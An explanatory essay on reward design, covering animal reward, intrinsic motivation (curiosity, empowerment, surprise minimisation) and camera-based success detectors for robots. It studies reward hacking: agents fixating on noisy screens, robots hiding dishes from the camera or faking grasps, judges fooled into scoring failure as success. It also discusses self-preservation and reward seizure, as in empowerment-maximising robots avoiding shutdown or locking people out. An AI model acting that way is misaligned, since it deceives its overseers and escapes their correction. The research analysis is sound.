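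The gut's signal is a proxy too, since the glucose-like molecule triggers it without providing energy. The molecule activated the vagus nerve in Buchanan and colleagues' recordings, and mice in Tan and colleagues' tests came to prefer it to acesulfame K. The mouth, the gut and the body's use of fuel seem to provide successive checks, each later than the one before but closer to the real benefit.

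Researchers still disagree about how the signal gets from the gut to the brain. *Learning of food preferences* lists several studies in which animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after branches of the vagus nerve were cut. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, a 2026 review, concludes that the work in mice doesn't establish that the same mechanisms determine children's food choices.

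According to a University of Helsinki text, it is also disputed whether sweetness is itself a reward or only a prediction of one. This matters because learning corrects predictions but not rewards. If sweetness were only a prediction, a rat that ate nothing but saccharin should eventually lose interest in it. The silencing experiments suggest a mixture of the two, with mice born liking sweetness and then learning which sweet things nourish them.

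### What Olds and Milner's rats did

James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in the early 1950s, found a way to reward a rat without taste, food or any bodily need. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir of Olds (2024) describes a rat in an open field with an electrode in its brain. Olds used a hand-held button to deliver quarter-second bursts of current, and noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last one. He and Milner then gave rats a lever that switched on the current. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), they reported that rats would press it for the stimulation alone. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the rats pressed about as fast as they would for natural rewards.

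The popular account is more dramatic. Olds titled a 1956 magazine article about the sites *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*. According to a figure from the textbook publisher Macmillan, some of his rats pressed the lever for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour. According to a French teaching sheet from ENS Lyon, the rat no longer even takes time to eat.

Later experiments support the claim that rats persistently press a lever for brain stimulation better than the claim that they starve doing it. In *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, Valenstein and Beer (1964) gave one rat access to a lever for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, about 840,000 in total, and showed no sign of stopping when the test ended. A rat can't live for 20 days without water, so this one presumably took breaks to drink. Its survival shows that constant access isn't always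 fatal, but doesn't rule out that other rats neglect food for stimulation.

Rats don't always want the strongest current. Purdue University Fort Wayne's page *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* describes an experiment with two levers. Both delivered a burst of stimulation, but one also raised the current slightly and the other lowered it. Two rats, tested for four and six hours, switched between the levers often enough to keep the current within a fairly narrow range. They kept stimulating themselves and may simply have found that level the most rewarding, so this isn't evidence of self-restraint.

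Lever pressing also doesn't show that an animal feels pleasure, because it measures how hard the animal will work. *Putting desire on a budget* describes research in which changing dopamine levels didn't alter which foods animals preferred when food was free, but extra dopamine made them work harder for preferred food when they had to earn it.

Keramati and Gutkin's formula may explain why the pressing can go on so long. A meal brings the body closer to its set point, so the next meal is less rewarding. Current through an electrode supplies no nutrition. If we model it as a bonus T with K equal to zero, the thousandth press would be as rewarding as the first. This resembles reward tampering because the reward no longer depends on the state of the body. But the researchers installed the electrode, so the experiment shows that an animal will use a direct route to reward once someone has built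 it, but doesn't show that the animal would plan to build one.

### Where the evaluator comes from

Evolution produced the animal's reward function. Animals whose brains rewarded sugar and punished injury tended to leave more offspring. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this account into a search problem. They separate the reward, which an agent learns from during its life, from its fitness, which measures how well that life went. For a given type of agent and range of environments, the optimal reward function is

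r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the history of an agent that learns from r in one environment, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and the average is over environments. Researchers call finding r* the optimal reward problem.

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained one point of fitness for every step on which it wasn't hungry. It got hungry again one step after eating, and it couldn't eat while thirsty. Drinking didn't directly add fitness. The food and water locations changed from one simulated life to the next, so each agent had to learn them. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and measured the average fitness each produced.

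| Agent's condition | Fitness per step | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The best reward function penalised thirst while the agent was hungry, although thirst didn't count towards fitness. Every function that beat the best fitness-based reward had such a penalty. Agents did best when the penalty was 0.04, the difference between the first two rows. When it was too large, they drank so often that they ate too little.

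A second experiment produced something like curiosity. The agent could eat only by opening a closed box and taking the food on the next step. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function penalised hunger less when a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Agents therefore practised opening boxes while they were empty, and could feed themselves as soon as food appeared.

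These rewards help because the agent is limited. The learning method that Singh and colleagues used eventually finds the best policy for any reward, so with unlimited experience a reward equal to fitness should do about as well as any other. But in a short life, the agent benefits from a hint that water matters. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, claim more generally that well-designed internal rewards can improve a limited agent's performance, and Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) describe how such rewards can make up for imperfect planning.

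A designer might therefore do better by giving an agent a reward that differs from the designer's own measure of success. The designer still needs that measure to compare possible rewards. Singh and colleagues could compare thousands of reward functions only because their simulation counted fitness exactly. The best reward function also depends on the environments used in the search. For example, a liking for sweetness is useful where sweet things contain sugar, but less useful where they contain saccharin instead.

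### Why people refuse addictive drugs

*The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of Byrnes's series on brain-like AI, treats innate drives such as pain and hunger as the brain's reward function. Someone who has never taken heroin may expect it to feel wonderful and still refuse it. Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton describes this as the value function overriding the reward. On this account, the person's value function has learned from ordinary life, where illness and broken friendships felt bad, so it gives the plan to take heroin a low score. The drug's reward can't change that score unless the person takes the drug.

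Suppose she values the plan at −5, one dose would deliver a reward of 100, and each experience moves her estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward she gets. After one dose, the value is −5 + 0.1 × 105 = 5.5, so the plan now looks attractive. This example greatly simplifies addiction, but it shows how refusing the drug can lead her to keep refusing it, because her estimate stays negative as long as she never tries it.

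She may refuse simply because she expects withdrawal, poverty and an early death, which would lower her total lifetime reward. In that case, her value function is predicting reward correctly, not overruling it. We could tell the two explanations apart by asking whether she would still refuse a drug that gave her the same pleasure for life with no later harm. Many people probably would refuse, but that is a guess, not an experimental result.

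Byrnes sees a dilemma for AI here. If an agent's value function predicted reward perfectly, the agent would find a plan to seize control of its own reward very attractive. If the function is wrong about that plan, the agent may leave its reward alone, but then its motives no longer match the reward function its designers wrote.

### Homeostatic rewards in artificial agents

Researchers have begun to build similar rewards into artificial agents. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews the theory and suggests using it in autonomous robots. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes tracking variables such as a robot's energy, heat and mechanical strain, and subtracting a penalty from its reward when they leave their preferred ranges. It suggests that this may keep success at a task from making up for severe internal instability. Subtraction alone doesn't guarantee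 that, because if the penalty for overheating is 10 and the reward for finishing a job is 50, the robot still gains by overheating to finish the job. The designer would need a penalty that always exceeds the possible gain, or a separate rule that stops the robot.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) applies the idea to helping. Its agents receive reward when their own drive falls. In one condition, an agent can also observe its partner's internal state, but this gives it no direct reason to help, because feeding a hungry partner leaves its own drive unchanged. If the designer couples the two states, so that the partner's need raises the agent's own drive, helping becomes rewarding. This is one way to implement Byrnes's distinction between recognising distress and wanting to relieve it. The agent would still gain by blocking the signal that carries its partner's distress.

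A homeostatic reward also encourages a machine to maintain itself, which could be useful in a robot that works far from its engineers. But if an agent can plan well, rewarding it for keeping its battery charged and its parts intact may also give it a reason to resist being switched off. Byrnes calls it a terrible idea to make self-preservation a goal in its own right, because of the risk of accidents with very capable AI.

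## Can an agent make a reward from its sensory stream when no task is given?

Singh and colleagues got something like curiosity by testing thousands of reward functions against a measure of fitness. Other researchers skip the fitness measure and write a formula that turns the agent's actions and observations into a reward, which they call intrinsic. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts the term to rewards that use only what the agent observes during its lifetime and no hidden properties of its environment. A reward tied to a task, such as the score in a video game, is extrinsic.

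An engineer can train an agent on the intrinsic reward alone or add it to the reward for a task:

r_t = r_t^ext + β r_t^int

where β sets how much the intrinsic part counts. Adding it helps when task rewards are rare. A robot that earns 1 only when it leaves a maze may wander for a very long time before it has anything to learn from.

### Rewarding prediction errors

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace curiosity rewards to two papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. In one of them, the agent has a world model, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. The agent's reward is the size of the model's error:

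r_t = ‖ŝ_{t+1} − s_{t+1}‖

Here ŝ_{t+1} is the prediction and s_{t+1} is what the agent then observes. The policy learns to find situations that the model predicts badly. The model trains on those situations, so its errors there shrink and the agent has to look elsewhere for reward.

Rewarding an agent for its prediction errors works poorly with camera images. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. Predicting where each leaf will be in the next image is extremely hard, so the agent would stay curious about the leaves even though they don't affect it. Pathak and colleagues wanted the reward to cover only things the agent controls or things that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else.

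They therefore trained a network to look at two successive images and guess which action the agent took between them. The network compresses each image s into a list of features, φ(s). It has no reason to keep the leaves, because they reveal nothing about the action. A second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and the reward is its error:

r_t = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

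where φ̂ is the prediction and η is a scaling factor. One test used a nine-room maze in the game Doom, where the agent earned 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. Even a perfect route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps. Curiosity let agents reach the goal after far fewer interactions with the maze. In Super Mario Bros., an agent with no reward from the game crossed a significant part of the first level.

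In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) then trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They used the game scores only for evaluation and hid the signal that a game had ended, because that signal reveals part of the task. For example, an agent can do well at Breakout if it simply earns 1 for every step it stays alive. The agents learned to avoid dying anyway, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict, so it earned them little curiosity reward.

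Agents that used the features from Pathak and colleagues scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Another agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

A random player is easy to beat, and in some games the curious agents did worse than one. Burda and colleagues also suggest that curiosity produced high scores in other games partly because designers lead players through a series of new challenges, so that points and novelty go together. In Breakout, for example, each brick the ball removes earns points and also leaves a more complicated pattern.

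### The noisy television

Suppose a screen in the maze shows 0 or 1 at each step, and a fair coin decides which. If the model predicts p, its average squared error is

½p² + ½(1 − p)²

This is smallest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. More data can't reduce it further, so an agent that watches the screen gets a reward of 0.25 at every step. In a room whose layout the model can learn, the error, and therefore the reward, might start at 1 and halve with each visit, falling below 0.25 on the fourth. An agent that plans well would visit the room two or three times and then watch the screen from then on.

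Researchers call this the noisy television problem. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as a reward-hacking policy. The policy involves no tampering, since the camera and the model both work as designed.

Burda and colleagues put the television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Without the television, agents whose only reward was 1 for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Adding the television slowed learning drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after long training. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that the features from Pathak and colleagues are vulnerable to a television with a remote control. The features can omit leaves that the agent doesn't move,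 but a picture that changes when the agent presses a button reveals which action it took.

Burda and colleagues point out that a regular pattern traps an agent just as true randomness does if the agent's model is too weak to learn the pattern or can't observe its cause. An agent rewarded for seeing unfamiliar images would soon stop getting reward from a screen that flips between two pictures, but *BAMDP Shaping* describes how a television with an endless supply of new pictures could keep it watching forever.

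### Rewarding learning progress

Schmidhuber's other proposal from 1991 rewards improvement instead of error. The agent earns the drop in the model's error after the model has trained on what it just saw:

r_t = (error before training) − (error after training)

In the learnable room, the reward starts high and falls to zero once the model has learned the layout. The screen should give no reward, because no model can learn to predict a fair coin.

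The result depends on how the agent measures the drop in error. Suppose the model predicts 0.5, the screen shows 1, and training moves the prediction a tenth of the way, to 0.55. The squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.2025. The agent gets a reward of 0.0475, although the model is no better at predicting the next flip. If the model stores one number for the screen and always moves it a tenth of the way, this reward is 0.19 times the squared prediction error, so the agent goes back to watching the screen. The reward disappears only if the training steps shrink. Bhaskara and Wang make the milder criticism that an estimate from a single sample is noisy and becomes accurate only as the world model does.

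In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. Researchers have since proposed several. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train a second network, g, to predict how large the model's error was on average before its latest update. The reward is

r_t = g(o_t, a_t) − ε_t

where ε_t is the logarithm of the updated model's squared error on a new observation, and g predicts the same logarithm for the older model. For the coin-flip screen, the error is 0.25 both before and after the update, so the reward is zero. If the error in a room falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. A fall from 0.004 to 0.002 also earns 0.69, so an agent can earn as much by perfecting small details. Hou and colleagues report that their agents explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents with earlier intrinsic rewards.

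Bhaskara and Wang instead subtract the error that would remain however long the model trained:

r_t = e(s_t, a_t) − c(s_t, a_t)

where e is the current error and c is an estimate from another network, the critic. For the screen, both numbers approach 0.25 and the reward approaches zero. For the learnable room, c approaches zero and the agent earns whatever error is left to remove. Bhaskara and Wang expect the critic to learn faster than the world model, because judging how predictable something is should be easier than predicting it. They tested the method in a small grid world with both learnable and random transitions. It produced a more accurate world model, in less time, than rewards for prediction error or for visiting rarely seen places. The simple grid isolates the effect of the reward, but it doesn't show how well the critic would cope with camera images.

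Another fix is to train several models and reward the agent where their predictions disagree. For the coin-flip screen, all the models end up predicting 0.5, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. Bhaskara and Wang object that running several models takes much more computation.

All these repairs separate what an agent can learn from what it can't, but they don't identify which knowledge is useful. The table-clearing robot could earn reward by learning how the dishwasher door moves or how each kind of cup breaks.

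### Empowerment

Learning progress eventually runs out in a kitchen that the robot knows thoroughly. Empowerment doesn't, because it measures how much the agent's actions could affect what it later senses. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, defined it as

E = max_{p(a)} I(A; S)

A is a sequence of n actions, and S is the sensor reading n steps later. I is their mutual information, the number of bits the reading reveals about which actions the agent took. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, p(a).

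When actions have deterministic results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. For example, an agent in a walled three-by-three grid might sense its position and, at each step, either stay or move one cell up, down, left or right.

| Starting cell | Cells it can reach in one step | Empowerment (bits) | Cells it can reach in two steps | Empowerment (bits) |
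|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |
| Middle of a side | 4 | 2.00 | 7 | 2.81 |
| Centre | 5 | 2.32 | 9 | 3.17 |

An agent rewarded for empowerment moves to the centre and stays there. It never needs to use its options, because the reward depends on what it could do.

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the same three researchers put a box on an unlimited grid. Without a box, the agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. When it is near a box it can see and push, its empowerment rises as high as 7.79 bits, or about 221 distinguishable outcomes, because it can also choose where the box ends up. If the agent can't see the box, being able to push it doesn't raise empowerment.

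Empowerment therefore depends on the sensors. The formula in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a matrix that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. In an example from *Empowerment*, an agent in total darkness can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. Maximising empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, even if they served no other purpose.

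The coin-flip screen adds no empowerment, because the agent can't influence the result. But the computation needed to calculate empowerment grows quickly. With five actions to choose from at each of ten steps, there are about 9.8 million possible action sequences. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) says that researchers often have to approximate empowerment instead.

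Klyubin and colleagues summarise the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open", and they give money, status and power as examples of what it favours. This could bring a robot into conflict with people. A robot that can turn a lamp on or off, and senses only the lamp, has 1 bit of empowerment. If a person reverses its choice at random a quarter of the time, that falls to 0.19 bits, and the robot could regain the rest by locking the person out. Klyubin and colleagues also suggest treating death as a state in which all actions have the same effect, so that empowerment is zero. This would give an agent a reason to avoid predators, and a robot could avoid being switched off for the same reason.

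A designer could try to maximise the person's empowerment instead of the robot's. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures the empowerment of a human who shares an environment with a robot, and notes that the formula has no goal variable. A robot could therefore keep all of a person's options open without knowing which one she wants.

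### Minimising surprise and the dark room

Curiosity rewards an agent for finding surprises, but the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposes that living things act to minimise surprise in the long run. In this theory, the surprise of a sensation s is −ln P(s | m), where m is the creature's model of the world, which includes what it expects to sense. The creature can reduce surprise by correcting its model or by acting so that its sensations match its expectations. Researchers call this active inference.

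Critics object that a creature that minimizes surprise should find a dark, empty room and stay there, because nothing there would surprise it. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection as a conversation in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Friston replies that surprise depends on what the creature expects, not on how much its sensations vary. An animal whose ancestors lived among light and food expects both, so it finds hunger in the dark highly surprising and leaves. Cave animals stay because they have different expectations.

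Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, give a formula for the value of a plan π:

Q(π) = −D_KL[P(s_T | s_t, π) ‖ P(s_T | m)]

The first distribution is where the plan will probably lead from the current state. The second is where the agent expects to end up, and it represents the agent's preferences. D_KL measures how far apart the two are. The formula splits into two parts:

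Q(π) = H[P(s_T | s_t, π)] + Σ P(s_T | s_t, π) ln P(s_T | m)

The first part, the entropy H, is larger when a plan leads to more varied outcomes. The second part is larger when the agent prefers those outcomes. Suppose a mouse expects to be in the pantry 49% of the time, the garden 49% and a dark cellar 2%. Another creature expects to be in the cellar 98% of the time and in each of the other two places 1%.

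| Plan | Value for the mouse | Value for the cellar creature |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the cellar | −3.91 | −0.02 |
| Stay in the pantry | −0.71 | −4.61 |
| Split time equally between pantry and garden | −0.02 | −3.91 |

The mouse leaves the cellar and does better by visiting two places than by staying in one. So an agent that follows the theory can explore as well as avoid the dark room. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that when an agent plans over time, terms that favour exploration follow from the mathematics and don't have to be added by hand.

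Friston's reply answers the objection, but only because the agent already has the expectations. Schwartenbeck and colleagues say that these preferences are fixed and don't depend on sensory input. Evolution can supply them to an animal, as it supplied the set points for temperature and blood sugar, but a designer has to supply them to a machine. According to *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, how people acquire such expectations "remains a key question".

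In the 2012 conversation, Thornton worries that the theory becomes true by definition if an agent may have any expectations at all. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* presents the same flexibility as a strength, because it lets researchers recast any objective as surprise minimisation. To reproduce a reward function r, a designer can make P(s | m) proportional to e^{r(s)}, so that ln P(s | m) equals r(s) minus a constant. She could therefore build a robot that expects the table to be clear 98% of the time, but she would be writing a reward function by choosing that number.

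### Curiosity in language models

Researchers have begun to use curiosity rewards with language models. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes a method called CDE, which adds a curiosity reward to verifiable rewards, such as those from a program's tests. The curiosity reward is based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a model, and on disagreement among several value estimates.

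Novelty is harder to define for text than for rooms in a maze. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can raise some novelty scores by writing incoherently. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments). If it picks them at random, each carries on average at least 15.6 bits of surprise under the model's normal predictions, far more than in sensible text. The model can thus earn reward from its own random output, as an agent can by watching a noisy television. Other methods reward a model for confidence instead, which causes other problems.

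A task reward helps only if the curiosity reward has a suitable weight. With a discount rate of 0.9 and a curiosity weight β of 1, watching the coin-flip screen forever is worth 2.5, while a reward of 1 at a goal twenty steps away is worth 0.14, so the agent watches the screen. Burda and colleagues used a β of 0.01 in some Atari tests, and curiosity improved the score in four games out of five. At that weight, the screen is worth 0.025, so the agent goes to the goal. But if the goal is forty steps away, it is worth only 0.016, and the agent watches the screen. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* notes that most current methods for language models keep such settings fixed, although the best values may change between tasks and during training.

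*Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* uses uncertainty to trigger a search rather than as a reward, so its agent has less to gain from confusing itself. When the agent is unsure how to use an unfamiliar app, it looks up information and writes itself a reference card.

### Why none of these rewards picks out a task

Intrinsic rewards can prepare an agent for tasks it receives later. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) describes research in which agents explore without a task reward and learn what the task is only afterwards. By then, an agent may have learned skills such as walking and built a good model of its surroundings. In Burda and colleagues' experiments, curiosity training on the first level of Super Mario Bros. helped agents explore the second level, but it helped less on the third, which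 takes place at night and has different colours.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that different intrinsic rewards could compensate for each other's failures. For example, empowerment gives an agent no reason to watch the coin-flip screen, and curiosity could draw it away from the centre of the grid. But a combined reward would still not account for what people want.

One owner might want the table cleared and another, with an identical kitchen and robot, might want it laid. If neither tells their robot, both robots have the same observations, actions and intrinsic reward, so nothing makes one learn to clear the table and the other learn to lay it. If the owners speak, the robots sense their words. But under a curiosity reward an order is just one more sound to predict, and under an empowerment reward the owner is just one more thing to influence, so someone has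 to write a rule that makes the owner's words count as instructions.

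## Can a robot judge from its own camera whether it has succeeded?

When an owner tells her robot to clear the table, she gives it a goal, which curiosity and empowerment don't provide. The robot still needs a number that measures how well it did. In a simulator, a program can calculate that number from the position of every dish, but in a kitchen the robot may have only a camera, so it needs a way to turn images into rewards.

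### From an image to a number

The simplest method compares the camera image with a photograph of the finished task:

r = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖²

Here o is the current image, g is the goal image, and φ turns an image into a list of numbers. If φ just lists the brightness of each pixel, the method works badly. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and each dish covers 100 pixels and differs from the table top by 0.5. Four dishes add 400 × 0.5² = 100 to the squared distance. If evening light makes every pixel 0.1 darker, that adds 10,000 × 0.1² = 100, so a full table at noon and an empty table at dusk earn the same reward. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) cites several methods that measure the distance between learned features instead of pixels. Someone must still clear the table once and photograph it, and a jug left in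 the photograph becomes part of the goal.

A success classifier can learn to ignore the jug. People collect images of finished and unfinished tables and train a network to output the probability that a new image shows a success. The reward is that probability, or a yes-or-no verdict based on it. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites VICE (Fu and colleagues, 2018) as an early use of such classifiers. The network learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, so if people photographed all the empty tables in the morning, it may learn to recognise morning light.

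Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, can reduce the owner's work to writing one sentence. One kind of model turns the image into a list of numbers x and the sentence into a list y, and the reward is their cosine similarity:

r = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Rocamonde and colleagues were among the researchers who took rewards from pretrained vision-language models, which give a high score when an image fits a sentence such as "an empty table". But Luo and colleagues point out that these models are known to be weak at telling where things are and which object has which colour, and both matter for an instruction such as "open the middle drawer".

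A fourth method estimates how much work is left. Ghasemipour and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, trained a model on recordings of people operating robots. Given an image and a goal, it predicts the number of time steps until the goal is reached, d(o, g). The reward is the fall in that prediction:

r_t = d(o_t, g) − d(o_{t+1}, g)

If the prediction falls from 40 steps to 35, the robot gets a reward of 5. If it then drops the part it was holding and the prediction jumps to 60, the reward is −25. As with Keramati and Gutkin's reward for reducing drive, the robot can't gain by undoing its work and redoing it. The task counts as complete when the prediction, d, falls below a very small number of steps. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this test much more reliable than training the model to give a separate yes-or-no answer.

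The prediction d estimates how long a human operator would need to finish the task from the current state, so it is a value function with its sign reversed. But the researchers freeze a copy of the model and use its predictions as the reward, so the robot's experience can't correct those predictions the way it would correct an ordinary value function.

| Source of the reward | What people still supply |
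|---|---|
| Distance to a goal image | A photograph of the finished task |
| Success classifier | Example images of success and usually of failure |
| Fit between image and sentence | The sentence, and the captioned images behind the model |
| Predicted steps remaining | Recordings of people doing tasks, and the instruction |

### What agents have learned from camera rewards

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested their method on robots that push coloured blocks around a board. A robot first imitated the human recordings, then practised moving one block to another while the frozen model determined the rewards and when each attempt counted as a success. One person watched three or four robots, put back blocks that fell off the table and reshuffled the board when necessary. After about 20 hours, the success rate rose from 62–63% to 87–88%. The practice added only about 3% to the number of block-to-block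 episodes.

The robots could also practise something the recordings didn't contain. The researchers replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which tends to spin when a robot pushes it in the wrong place. Over about eight hours of practice, two robots improved from 63% to 85% and learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips. The general knowledge in the underlying vision-language model seems to have been essential, because in simulation a reward model with the same design but no pretraining gave little useful guidance when recordings were scarce.

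This work, which was finished in April 2024 but appeared in 2025, also showed two limits. In a simulated task where two arms had to push a peg fully into a socket, none of the four cameras could show whether the peg had reached the end, so the researchers had to add a small bonus based on the simulator's own record. They also found that success rates can peak and then fall as training continues, and suspected that the robots were optimising the learned reward too hard.

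Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 uses a more general judge. The agent plays video games from the images on the screen, so nothing can physically block its view, but its success still has to be judged from pixels. In *SIMA 2* (2025), one Gemini model proposes tasks and another scores videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The SIMA team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of videos.

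The agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, a game it had not trained on. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. However, the same Gemini judge scored both the training and these results, so the scores could also have risen because the agent had learned what the judge rewards, such as videos without unnecessary movements. In a better test, a person instructed the agent to advance through the game's technology tree. It got much further than it had before practising and built a shelter within an hour, which it couldn't have done just by producing videos that the judge would score highly.

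*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) relied on less human help. The robots began with random movements and received no demonstrations of the task. At each step, a video model wrote out its reasoning about what had changed since the last one and estimated progress on a scale from −100 to 100. That estimate determined the reward. The robots learned 24 of 40 unfamiliar tasks. With GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or other reward models as judges, they learned fewer than ten, and they quickly found behaviour that the two general-purpose models wrongly scored as success. Both now have stronger successors, so the size of this gap may be out of date.

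People still contributed to SOLE-R1 through the more than 40,000 videos used to make its training examples. The researchers had no measure of progress for videos of real robots, so they assumed that later frames in an expert's video showed the task closer to completion. They created examples of lost progress by playing parts of the videos backwards.

### Why an accurate detector can reward failure

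Suppose the table-clearing robot makes 1,000 attempts and really succeeds in 100. Its success detector recognises 95% of successes and wrongly reports success in 5% of failures. It therefore reports 95 real successes and 45 false ones, and the share of reported successes that are real is

95 / (95 + 45) = 68%

A robot that learns from scratch gets its least trustworthy rewards at the start, when few of its attempts succeed. If 1% of attempts succeed, only 16% of the successes the detector reports are real, compared with 95% if half of attempts succeed.

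This arithmetic treats false alarms as bad luck, but they usually have causes that a robot can learn to reproduce. Suppose that in all 45 false alarms the robot had pushed the dishes behind the cereal box, where the camera couldn't see them. Many training methods keep the new policy close to the old one. The best policy under such a constraint makes each kind of attempt x more or less common according to its reward:

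p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) · e^{r(x)/τ}

A smaller τ allows the robot's behaviour to change more. With τ = 0.25 and a reward of 1 for a reported success and 0 otherwise, the behaviour changes as follows.

| Result of an attempt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Clears the table | 10% | 61% |
| Hides the dishes behind the box | 4.5% | 29% |
| Fails visibly | 85.5% | 10% |

Hiding the dishes has become more than six times as common, though an owner who looked only at the success rate would be delighted. The detector hasn't changed, but it now reports success in 74% of failures instead of 5%. The 5% applied to the old policy's failures, and training has replaced most of those with the kind that the detector reports as successes.

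If training continues without the constraint, the result gets worse. A robot that always clears the table earns 0.95 on average because the detector misses some successes, while a robot that always hides the dishes earns 1. Hiding them may also be easier to learn.

Africa and Ting's robotic gripper learned to look as if it were grasping an object by moving in front of it. This can work because a single camera image records directions but doesn't directly record distances. An object of width w at distance z covers a width of f·w/z in the image, where f depends on the lens, so a gripper 10 centimetres wide and half a metre away looks as wide as something 20 centimetres wide at a metre. A gripper that closes on empty air in front of a ball can therefore look as if it has closed on the ball, even to a person who sees only that image. The illusion is easier to produce than a real grasp because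 the gripper only has to line up roughly with the ball, not make accurate contact.

In a more recent example, from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent was trained on a nut-assembly task using a general vision-language model's judgments of whether it had succeeded. The model often classified the task as complete before the nut was in place. The agent earned more and more reward during training but never completed the task.

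### When success and the wrong result rise together

The nut-assembly failure is easy to notice by checking the true result, because success stays at zero. Luo and colleagues found a failure that such a check can miss. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. They counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer further out and didn't complete the task. They compared training on rewards from Robometer, a 2026 model that scores videos of robots, with training on rewards from the simulator's record of the middle drawer, then ran the resulting policies on a real arm.

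| Reward during training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on the camera reward raised success by about ten points and wrong-drawer failures by slightly more, while training on the true result raised only success. The real-arm results are less precise because each row comes from 120 trials, but the 14-point difference in wrong-drawer failures still exceeds its margin of error of about 10 or 11 points.

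Robometer would also have passed an ordinary accuracy test. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy's attempts, it scores the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure is a wrong-drawer attempt, that falls to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure obscures this weakness because the other failures are about five times as common and much easier to recognise. Given that mix, Robometer must have ranked successes above the other failures about 91% of the time.

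Attempts that opened the wrong drawer became more common during training, even though Robometer scored them no higher than successes. According to Luo and colleagues, an outcome becomes more common when it scores higher than the attempts it can replace. Most of the starting policy's attempts barely moved anything and scored low, so training replaced them with attempts that looked like progress, whichever drawer the robot opened.

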